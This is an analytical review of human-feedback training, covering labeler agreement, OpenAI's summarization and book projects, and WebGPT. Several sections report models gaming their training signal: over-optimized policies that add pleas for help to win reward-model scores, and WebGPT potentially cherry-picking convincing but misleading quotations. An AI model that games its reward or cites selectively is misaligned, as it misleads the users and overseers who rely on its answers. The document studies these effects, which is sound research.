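If a share p of labelers would choose the more popular of two summaries, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect reward model always predicts the more popular summary, so it matches a labeler with probability p. If all comparisons are equally hard, 72% agreement means p is about 0.83, so a perfect model would match a labeler about 83% of the time.

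Suppose instead that labelers all agree on 44% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 56%. Two labelers still agree 72% of the time, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72. But a perfect model would also match a labeler's choice only 72% of the time, because it can do no better than chance on the even splits. The ceiling on accuracy for the 2020 training data is therefore between 72% and 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons.

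The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of 2020 matched labelers about as often as labelers matched one another. It matched researchers 78% of the time on the small baseline's summaries, the same rate as a labeler. Its agreement rate may have been close to its ceiling or as much as 10 points below it.

More recent work still treats agreement between people as the limit on model performance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, at least three experts judged each pair of research reports, and they agreed 71.4% of the time, or 0.43 after correction for chance. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for their trained models, the best of which reached 65.68%. But they scored the models against the experts' majority vote, which is more consistent than one expert's choice. If all the comparisons were equally hard, a perfect model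 would match a majority of three about 92% of the time. The ceiling would be 71.4% only if experts were equally likely to choose either report in every disputed comparison.

### What three votes would have added

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the 2020 comparisons that enough labelers had judged.

That is less than one might expect. If three labelers each matched the researcher 72% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would match with probability

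0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Shared errors could explain the shortfall, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all three labelers make, such as overlooking the same invented fact. Voting can also amplify a shared preference. When both summaries came from the final policy, a single labeler chose the longer one 56% of the time, but the majority of a group chose it 80% of the time (± 9). The sample is tiny, so the true gap is probably smaller.

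Noise in the researchers' own choices explains most of the shortfall without any shared errors. Imagine that each comparison has one answer that careful people would eventually settle on. A researcher picks it 84% of the time, which makes two researchers agree 73% of the time, as they did. A labeler picks it 82% of the time. A labeler and a researcher then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

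0.82 × 0.84 + 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.72

A majority of three such labelers is right 91% of the time but matches the researcher only 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%, because the researcher is often the one who is wrong when they disagree. Even a perfect labeler would match this researcher only 84% of the time.

This calculation depends on each comparison having a settled answer, and some may have none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that training on human comparisons assumes that each person has a preference between the responses, that the labeling task captures it, and that combining conflicting answers recovers a true signal. According to the paper, these assumptions hold to varying degrees, and researchers lack the tools to tell how well they hold for a given label. Labelers split four to three on the post about shopping for a wedding dress, and more votes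 would mostly have measured how evenly people divide. Ziegler and colleagues similarly warned in 2019 that averaging more labels does not solve all the practical problems of an ambiguous task.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, which was probably the right choice for training. The evidence in N labels with random errors is roughly proportional to N × (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that a label is right. With the figures above, 3,000 labels on 3,000 different comparisons give 3,000 × 0.64², or about 1,230 units of evidence. Using the same 3,000 labels for majority votes of three on 1,000 comparisons gives 1,000 × 0.83², or about 690. Majority votes make more sense for testing finished models, where the aim is a reliable verdict on each case.

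### Confidence thresholds and weaker labelers

In the 2020 work, researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected 80% agreement. The threshold would be lower for a cautious labeler who seldom marked strong confidence than for an overconfident one.

The researchers used only the labels above these thresholds to choose between reward models. This made the test more reliable but also easier, since people tend to be confident when the difference between two summaries is obvious. A reward model's accuracy on those comparisons would overstate how well it predicts labels in general, and two models that differ mainly on close comparisons might look equally good.

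*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a similar decision in 2026. The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences because participants' slight preferences had proved unstable. They also discarded 151 of 972 judgments for reasons that included failed attention checks.

Leaving low-confidence labels or weaker labelers out of training did not improve the 2020 reward model, and the rough rule for evidence shows how this can happen. Under that rule, 1,000 labels that are right 82% of the time provide about 410 units of evidence. A labeler who matches researchers only 65% of the time, the bottom of the reported range, would be right about 72% of the time after allowing for the researchers' own errors. Adding 500 such labels would lower average accuracy to 79% but raise the total to about 490 units. If the added labels were right only 60% of the time, the total would fall to about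 365. It can therefore make sense to fire the very worst labelers, as the researchers did, but keep the labels of those who are merely below average. However, the rule assumes that errors are random rather than the result of consistent bad habits.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

More expert judges have not agreed much more often. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, had people from the relevant occupations compare documents, spreadsheets and other work products without knowing who or what had made them. The experts spent more than an hour on average on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. WebGPT's labelers spent about 10 minutes on each comparison and agreed with one another 73% of the time. The tasks are too different to rank the judges,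 but extra time and expertise evidently do not remove close calls.

Higher figures tend to come from easier pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers, above the 60% to 75% found in earlier work. Each pair came from two different language models, so the answers were probably less alike than two from the same model would be. In the same paper, language models used as judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they were not necessarily more accurate than people, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

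### What agreement cannot show

The 77% from 2020 measures how often labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers. It doesn't measure whether the researchers' judgment was good, and other experts might have set a different standard.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice of judges matters, using a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of model responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer. They picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum because these were the pairs on which each group was most certain.

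Another of Jha's comparisons, between the researchers who created a benchmark called MT-Bench and experts they had recruited, is closer to OpenAI's situation. On 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the groups differed 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. In both datasets, the two groups still ranked six AI models in the same order, because their differences mostly canceled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so Jha suspects that it would inherit the differences, though he tested this only for language models used as judges. All three judges he tried agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

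Agreement rates also don't record why people chose a summary. A researcher might prefer summary B because it is accurate, while a labeler might prefer it because it is longer or copies the post. They count as agreeing, and the reward model is trained on the same label either way. Their choices differ only when the more accurate summary isn't the one that is longer or copies more, and a policy trained to maximize reward is likely to produce such cases.

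A labeler and a researcher could also agree because the same one-sided quotations had misled them both. Nakano and colleagues expected cited passages to raise agreement, because checking a claim against a quotation is easier than researching it from scratch. They also warned that judging answers this way rewards a model for choosing quotations that labelers will find convincing, even if those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

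## Whether the preferred summaries were better

In 2020, labelers preferred summaries from models trained on human comparisons over the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The models may have learned to summarize well, but their summaries were also longer, the Reddit users' summaries were often poor, and OpenAI's own labelers, whose choices had trained the reward model, judged the final models.

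### The 2020 results

OpenAI had each model summarize posts held back from training, then asked labelers to choose between the model's summary and the one the post's author had written. Labelers chose summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They chose summaries from a supervised baseline about ten times as large 43% of the time, and those from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 70% of the time.

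If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 61% and 43% against the same summaries imply that labelers would prefer the small feedback model to the large baseline about 67% of the time. The comparison was slightly unfair to the baselines, because Stiennon and colleagues had trained them at a lower numerical precision and forgot to correct for it. They estimated that the correction would have helped the baselines less than a 20% increase in model size, which is small compared with the tenfold difference in size between the two models.

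Labelers gave an overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, 20% of those from the supervised baseline of the same size, and 23% of the human-written ones. The feedback models beat the baselines on all four axes, with the largest gain on coverage.

In one published example, a 20-year-old with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she got no shifts that week. The supervised baseline wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", and the labeler gave its summary 3 overall. The feedback model's summary got the facts right and scored 5. The poster's own summary scored 6, with the same marks for accuracy and coverage but a higher mark for coherence.

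### Length

The feedback models wrote summaries near the top of the allowed length, and longer summaries can cover more. To separate the effect of length from the rest, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their comparisons:

P(labeler prefers A) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ log(length of A / length of B) )

Here s_A and s_B are the fitted strengths of the two sources, and γ measures how much relative length affects the choice. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is 0 and only the difference in strength matters. This adjustment lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model over the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. The model's lead in strength fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of it. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that model and its supervised baseline.

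The formula assumes that length has the same effect whoever wrote the summary, which may be wrong. But the researchers also compared summaries of similar length, and the feedback model beat both the supervised baseline and the human-written summaries across the whole range of lengths. They could make this comparison because they had limited the length of the human-written summaries, so the lengths overlapped.

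Some of the extra length probably came from the reward model. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, people preferred the longer version about 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher about as often. A policy trained against this reward model would therefore learn to write longer summaries than the labelers' choices justified.

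The adjusted figure may not be the fairer one. A summary may be longer because it includes something important, and the regression removes the credit for that too. Stiennon and colleagues called the trade-off between length and coverage within their token limit an arbitrary decision. The 65% and 70% figures measure slightly different things, but by either measure the model's summaries were preferred more than half the time.

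### Copying

The 2019 summarizers had learned to copy whole sentences, so the researchers checked whether later ones did the same. They found the longest series of word pairs that appeared in the same order in both the summary and the source, then divided its length by the number of word pairs in the summary.

| Summaries by | Overlap, Reddit | Overlap, news |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | 67% and 61% | 76% and 76% |
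| Supervised baselines, same sizes | 49% and 49% | 60% and 57% |
| Feedback models, same sizes | 53% and 46% | 65% and 51% |
| Highlights written by news editors | no figure | 37% |

The larger feedback model copied less than its baseline on both kinds of text, so copying can't explain its lead. The smaller one copied a little more than its baseline. Labelers didn't reward copying much once the models improved. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, labelers chose the one with more overlap with the source text 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

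### What the models were competing against

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, pointed out in its discussion of OpenAI's announcement that the human-written summaries varied in quality, so beating them did not mean the model was superhuman. Reddit users write these summaries quickly and for free. A supervised baseline learns to imitate both the careless and the good ones, while a model trained on comparisons can learn to tell them apart.

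The news articles were a test of whether the skill carried over to other texts. The feedback models had trained only on Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 7 for this test:

| Summaries by | Average length in characters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback model trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
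| Supervised model trained on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| News editors (the highlights) | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched the model trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long. Its scores rose by 0.87 points for every 100 extra characters, and the researchers suggested that it would have done better with longer summaries. That is plausible, but it is hard to say by how much, because the model's summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters either way. Extending the trend to 314 characters gives a score of about 6.5, higher than any in the table, but there is no evidence that the trend continues that far.

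The table also shows that scoring higher than the highlights means little. Both T5, which had learned to imitate them, and lead-3, which only copies text from the article, did so. In one example, a Dutch company hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The highlights said what the robots were made of and who had created them, but left out the company and the event. The highlights scored 3, and lead-3 scored 7.

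The researchers found many faults like this one when they checked 143 articles. Labelers had preferred lead-3 by three points or more on 20 of them, and excluding those 20 would have cut lead-3's 0.69-point advantage over the highlights by about 0.5 points. The researchers warned against treating the highlights as ideal summaries. On Reddit, rules that copied text scored poorly, so the feedback models' win there was harder to achieve.

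A fairer test would have included a supervised baseline trained on better summaries, which labelers could have written in the thousands of hours they spent on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues called this too expensive and listed its absence as a limitation. Without that baseline, the 2020 results don't show whether comparisons were a better use of labelers' time than writing summaries, or whether any careful human work would have beaten imitating Reddit users.

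Wu and colleagues ran a version of the missing test a year later, on passages from books. The same trained labelers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, and the researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models on different amounts of each. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison took a third as long to collect as a demonstration, so the mixed data used about a third less labeler time in both cases. This supports using comparisons once a model is fairly good, but it does not show how much of the 2020 lead over the supervised baselines would have remained with better demonstrations.

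### The same labelers as judges

The 2020 team did not describe a separate group of judges for its final evaluations, so the same labelers probably both trained and judged the model, a risk that Ziegler and colleagues had called "perilous" in 2019. Training pushes a model to exploit any quirk in how its labelers judge, so those labelers may overrate it. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist compared this to testing a model on its training data, since a model trained on what certain people like will produce text those people like unless something has gone badly wrong. The supervised baselines had never learned from those labelers' choices, so they were at a disadvantage.

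Stiennon and colleagues relied mainly on labelers' agreement with researchers to rule this out. On the comparisons behind the main results, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time (± 3). That is good evidence against a repeat of 2019, when labelers overwhelmingly chose copied summaries that the researchers thought were worse.

The agreement between labelers and researchers is weaker evidence of how large the model's advantage was. Suppose labelers choose the model's summary 70% of the time and researchers disagree with them on 27% of comparisons. If the disagreements fall evenly on both sides, researchers also choose the model's summary 70% of the time. If only the labeler chose the model's summary in every disagreement, the researchers' figure drops to 43%. That extreme is unlikely because researchers disagreed with one another about as often, which suggests that most of the disagreement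 was noise. But the team did not publish how often researchers themselves chose each model's summaries, which would have settled the question.

Agreement with researchers also can't show that other readers would have preferred the same summaries. Using new judges, like those the WebGPT team later hired for one of its evaluations, is a better way to check this.

### Whether reinforcement learning was needed

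In the rest of their critique, posted on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's method combined two nearly unrelated ideas: learning a reward model from human choices, and using reinforcement learning to raise a score given to a whole text. The second would work the same way with any score. The results looked good, but the experiments didn't show how much each part had contributed, and reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable.

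They suggested that people could mark individual words instead. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the error is in the last word, and training could make that word less likely in that place. A choice between two whole summaries doesn't show where the error is, so training has to recover that information from a single score.

One reader replied that this amounted to the same method with a horizon of one token, meaning that each word is judged on its own instead of sharing credit for the whole text. nostalgebraist answered that setting a horizon only makes sense if rewards arrive along the way, and OpenAI's arrived only at the end. Gwern, another blogger, had tried the 2019 method on tunes in text notation and had little success, despite rating the samples himself. He had suspected that the reward model was missing his subtler preferences, and saw the 2020 results as a sign that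 larger models could learn them. Another reader gave most of the credit to better labels and larger models.

Marking individual words would suit invented facts but would not help much with omissions, which can't be traced to any single word. The models trained on human feedback improved most on coverage, so a method that judged only individual words might have missed much of that gain.

Later work largely supported nostalgebraist on whether reinforcement learning was needed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method matched or improved on the quality of earlier methods in summarization and was much simpler to run. It still learned from choices between whole texts, as OpenAI's reward models had.

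### Pushing too hard against the reward model

Whether preferred summaries are better also depends on how strongly the policy was optimized against the reward model. In the test with lighter KL penalties, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences, an effect called over-optimization.

The worst samples came from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from its supervised baseline, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies. All eight published samples contain the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting" and end with a plea for help that includes "pls" or "please", though they still convey the rough gist of each post. The plea may come from a flaw in the reward models. On posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories where people don't usually ask for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the human-written summary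 higher with "What should I do?" added to the end about two thirds of the time. The larger reward model did so about a quarter of the time.

In the best-of-n test, the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those picked by the reward model, and then got worse much faster. For a given average reward, labelers thought best-of-n summaries and those from reinforcement learning were about equally good.

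Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and then checked the results with the large model.

Part of the problem is simple selection. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, picking high scores also picks lucky errors. With normally distributed quality and error, the expected share of the gain that is real is

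Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If true quality and the score's error have equal variance, a summary that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This effect shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss. True quality eventually fell, so either the errors also behaved differently on unusual texts or there was another cause.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed two curves:

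best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the errors catch up. In the best-of-n case, quality peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the achievable quality, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimize more. The KL penalty did not improve quality at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this last result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the 2020 penalty worked mainly by limiting how far the policy went.

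More recent work asks how much extra data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, doubling the number of comparisons from 65,000 to 130,000 raises the data limit by only about 3%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, improvement grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The law has not yet been tested with human labels.

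*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall, with GPT-4 as the judge, in methods that train directly on comparisons without a reward model. Correcting for length during training did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

### Summaries by newer models

It is still unclear whether newer models write better summaries than people, largely because human summaries vary so much. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rank human-written summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human-written summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of pairings. Raters found it more informative and more faithful to the source, but found the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries more coherent. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries, which the models could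 not have seen in training, the human advantage grew. The tests covered news, popular science, academic talks, EU law and Chinese literature, but no social media posts, so they don't show how these models would compare with Reddit users.

Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference can reward fluent writing over content. Their concern is fair for headline figures like the 61% from 2020, but the largest gain in that project was in coverage, which measures content.

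Other studies found closer or opposite results. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), 52% of responses ranked the human-written summary first, and Claude Sonnet came second. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents and typically scored the models' summaries above the human-written ones.

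Researchers now often use language models as judges, which raises the problem of shared tastes again. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that such judges prefer machine-written summaries to human-written ones, even when a smaller model wrote them, and that the preference is stronger when the two summaries share fewer words. Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they used their own five models as judges. The models preferred the human-written summaries in 70% to 95% of pairings. Liu and colleagues had excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries, which may explain the difference, but the studies also used different texts and different models.

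## Judging whole books and cited answers

A labeler can check two short summaries of a Reddit post by reading the post, but labelers in the two 2021 projects had to judge texts that were harder to check. Judging a summary of a novel properly means reading the novel, and judging an answer to a science question may take an afternoon of research. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of training a system on tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate. Wu and colleagues dealt with it by splitting book summarization into pieces small enough to check, and Nakano and colleagues required their model to quote its sources.

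### A tree of summaries

A simple program splits the book into passages, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks, and the model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarizes the joined text in at most 192 tokens. Above that level, the model condenses up to eight summaries at a time into one of at most 384 tokens, until one summary covers the whole book. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and usually takes four levels.

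A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives summaries of earlier parts of the book, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens it can read at once.

At each point in the tree, a labeler read a short text and chose between two summaries, much as in the 2020 tasks. The instructions named coverage, accuracy and coherence as the main criteria. Higher in the tree, labelers could also give credit for abstraction, meaning that a summary described larger themes instead of listing events. Because the 2020 labelers had favored longer summaries, Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge how well each summary used its length, and found that length then had little effect on ratings.

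Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. At the lowest level this was a passage of the book, and at higher levels it was a set of summaries written by a model. If one of those summaries had the wrong character dying, labelers further up had to treat the death as fact. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers and models to go back to the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read too little text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

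### The cost of reading whole books

Labelers took 12 hours or more to read a novel and over an hour to write a summary of it. Each summary in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including reading. Thirteen hours is 52 times 15 minutes, which is the source of the paper's figure of "over 50x" per data point. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 labels in the tree, the team could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

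The figure assumes that each reading of a book produces one data point. A labeler who has finished a novel could write several summaries of it, but the team found it hard to get summaries that differed much. The labeler could also compare many pairs of model-written summaries. Judging 30 pairs at five minutes each would add 2.5 hours to the 12 hours of reading, for an average of 29 minutes per comparison. In the tree, a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, or about four minutes each, so whole-book comparisons would take about seven times as long, not 50. But all 30 would concern the same book, so they would probably be less useful for training the reward model than 30 comparisons from different books.

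The tree also saved labor in a way the researchers had not planned. For much of the project, they collected labels only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joined them. A model trained on these labels did about as well on whole books as models trained on every part of the tree. The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

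### What readers of the books thought

To test the finished summaries, the researchers paid two people to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the other reader's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. At 13 hours per reader per book, the reading alone came to more than 1,000 hours.

The researchers chose recent books because GPT-3 had already learned about many older ones in training. When they gave GPT-3 questions about older books and film scripts without any of the text, its answers scored better than the best published results on all but one measure. The model also replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort" when summarizing a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters had been renamed.

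More than 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries of the 2020 books scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of the project, gives 6 as about the average score of a human-written summary. The paper's abstract reports the result as about 5% of books, but its results section counts summaries, and each model wrote three per book. Five percent of 120 summaries is six, which is weak evidence that the model sometimes matched people. On average, its summaries were much worse than the labelers' own.

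A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, one of those that scored 2, confuses the characters. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors, who include her best friend, Mo. In the summary, the crash kills Mo, who appears at a wedding two paragraphs later. The summary also describes Finn's brother Oz as someone else's brother. Labelers reported that mix-ups between characters were the most frequent and serious fault of the summaries. They also complained that the model often missed the essence of a story, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

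Some mistakes start at the bottom of the tree, in the summaries of single passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance, but the passage alone does not. Other mistakes come from leaving things out. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and by then it has dropped out of the summaries. Training did not correct this, because the model was rewarded for each summary separately and got no credit for keeping a detail that turned out to matter 100 pages later.

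Readers rated summaries of whole books well below the ratings labelers gave any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, since mistakes from every level carry over into the final summary. The summaries also tended to read like lists of events. The model did better on the six nonfiction books, which were all among the 11 books with the highest average ratings.

Systems that write research reports have the same trouble today. They pass material between several agents, which are copies of a model or different models with separate jobs, such as searching, taking notes and writing the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) and, like the book project, judged each agent's text only against what that agent had received. Agents that summarized a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences that needed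 a citation. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of such sentences.

These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts. A language model judged the sentences, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving the report-writing agent extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, and told it to avoid uncited material. The share of claims that the cited sources supported rose by 5%. This is some evidence for going back to the original text, an idea that Wu and colleagues had dropped.

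### A browser made of text

WebGPT's browser presents the web as plain text. At each step the model receives the question, the quotations it has collected, a list of its past actions and part of the current page. It replies with one command, such as searching with Microsoft's Bing, following a link, scrolling, finding a phrase on the page or quoting from it. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the list and the quotations are its only record of earlier pages.

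In a sample from the WebGPT paper, someone asks how to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The record shows a search, a click on a page from a birdwatching site, and a quotation saying that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.

The quoting command works only if the words appear on the page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. The browser stores each quoted passage with the page title and site name. If the model has at least one quotation when it stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and its quotations and writes an answer from them.

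GPT-3 could not use this browser at first because it had not learned the commands, so labelers demonstrated the task in a version with buttons and a normal page layout. This version gave them almost the same information and actions as the model had. The model learned to imitate their commands and answers.

### Seven steps and one verdict

After that, labelers compared pairs of answers, each with its cited passages. Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to research the questions, which would have been difficult and subjective. They asked whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable source backed it or that it was common knowledge. The full procedure had seven steps:

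1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. The labeler then skips the rest.
2. Read one answer and its cited passages.
3. Rate how trustworthy each source is that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Say which answer is better on several separate points: unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what has more or less support, and coherence.
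7. Give an overall verdict on which answer is more useful.

The instructions told labelers to use their own judgment for the verdict but to consider five things, roughly in this order: whether the answer contained unsupported information, whether it answered the core question, whether it added anything helpful, whether it was coherent and cited correctly, and how much of it was irrelevant. Support came first, whereas accuracy had come third in the 2020 instructions for summaries.

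One published answer, to a question about why some words count as "bad", opens by saying that everyone has learned not to use certain words in public. It cites nothing for this, but a labeler could accept it as common knowledge. It then says that bad words tend to concern things people dislike discussing, such as bathroom functions, and cites a Vermont Public Radio page. The quoted passage makes the same point in nearly the same words, so a labeler can confirm the claim quickly. The model had also collected two passages from other sites that the answer does not cite.

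For most of the project, labelers had to complete the whole procedure on only 10% of comparisons. On the other 90%, only the overall verdict was required, and steps such as rating sources and marking claims were optional. Late in the project, the researchers required ratings for unsupported information and coherence on every comparison. The paper does not report how often labelers did the optional work. Comparisons took about 10 minutes on average, which suggests that many labelers did more than glance at the two answers.

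The researchers trained the reward model only on labelers' overall verdicts, given on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison counted as a win for one side or a tie. They also tried training the model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps could therefore affect WebGPT only by making labelers think harder before giving their verdict.

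### Supported and true

WebGPT's labelers judged whether the cited passages supported a claim. This differs from judging whether the claim was true, because a cited passage can be wrong, or the model can leave out the passage that would have supported a true claim.

Nakano and colleagues published an example of WebGPT quoting unreliable sources. When asked "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?", the model answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The claim is false, but if the quoted page says the same, anyone who only compares the answer with its quotations would find nothing wrong.

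The full procedure guarded against this by not counting a passage from an unreliable source as support. A labeler who rated the source would probably have marked the claim as unsupported. But rating sources was optional on nine comparisons in ten, and it works only if labelers can recognize an unreliable source. The question also came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out common misconceptions, and few training questions were like it. Nakano and colleagues thought that training on deliberately misleading questions would help.

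Checking claims one at a time also misses what an answer leaves out. The researchers asked the imitation-trained 175-billion-parameter model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty of the answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. Such an answer might give a lopsided picture of weddings even if every detail in it were supported.

The researchers therefore worried that models would learn to "cherry-pick" convincing passages. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI wrote that there were already signs of this, and that citing sources would eventually not be enough to judge whether an answer is accurate. It also warned that citations give answers an air of authority, which can hide basic errors.

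Nakano and colleagues pointed out that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. To test this, they wrote 60 questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, with a skeptical, a neutral and a believing version for each topic. One believing question, "Which part of the tongue detects sweetness?", assumes that different parts of the tongue detect different tastes. Believing questions seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the model endorsed the false belief, and larger models rejected such beliefs more often than smaller ones.

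As a remedy, the researchers suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim so that a person can weigh the two sides. They did not try it in this project.

### How WebGPT's answers fared

The main version of WebGPT was the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64 selection, and it browsed separately for each of the 64 answers. The researchers first compared the selected answers with ones that labelers had written using the same browser. Both came with cited passages, and labelers judged them by the same procedure as in training. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

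A model that only imitated its demonstrators would not usually beat them, so the result suggests that the comparisons improved WebGPT. Labelers rated WebGPT and the demonstrators about equally on factual accuracy, so the result doesn't show that WebGPT was more truthful.

The second comparison was with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The researchers removed all citations and passages from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit answers seldom have them, and gave newly hired contractors a single page of instructions. They asked the contractors to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who had asked, and to look up any claims they were unsure of with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

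The new contractors had not helped to train the reward model, so their judgments avoid the main weakness of the 2020 evaluation. They also had to judge whether claims were true without supporting passages. But the Reddit answers were easier to beat, because many questions there get only a few careless replies. People also go to the forum for original, simple explanations, and the researchers did not want answers judged on those qualities. WebGPT's style was different enough that contractors could probably tell which answer came from Reddit. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful for reasons like these.

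WebGPT's answers beat the demonstrators' 56% of the time and Reddit's 69% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that the demonstrators' answers would beat Reddit's about 64% of the time. This estimate is rough because the judges and instructions differed between the two comparisons, but it suggests that any educated person with a search engine and 15 minutes could have achieved most of WebGPT's lead over Reddit.

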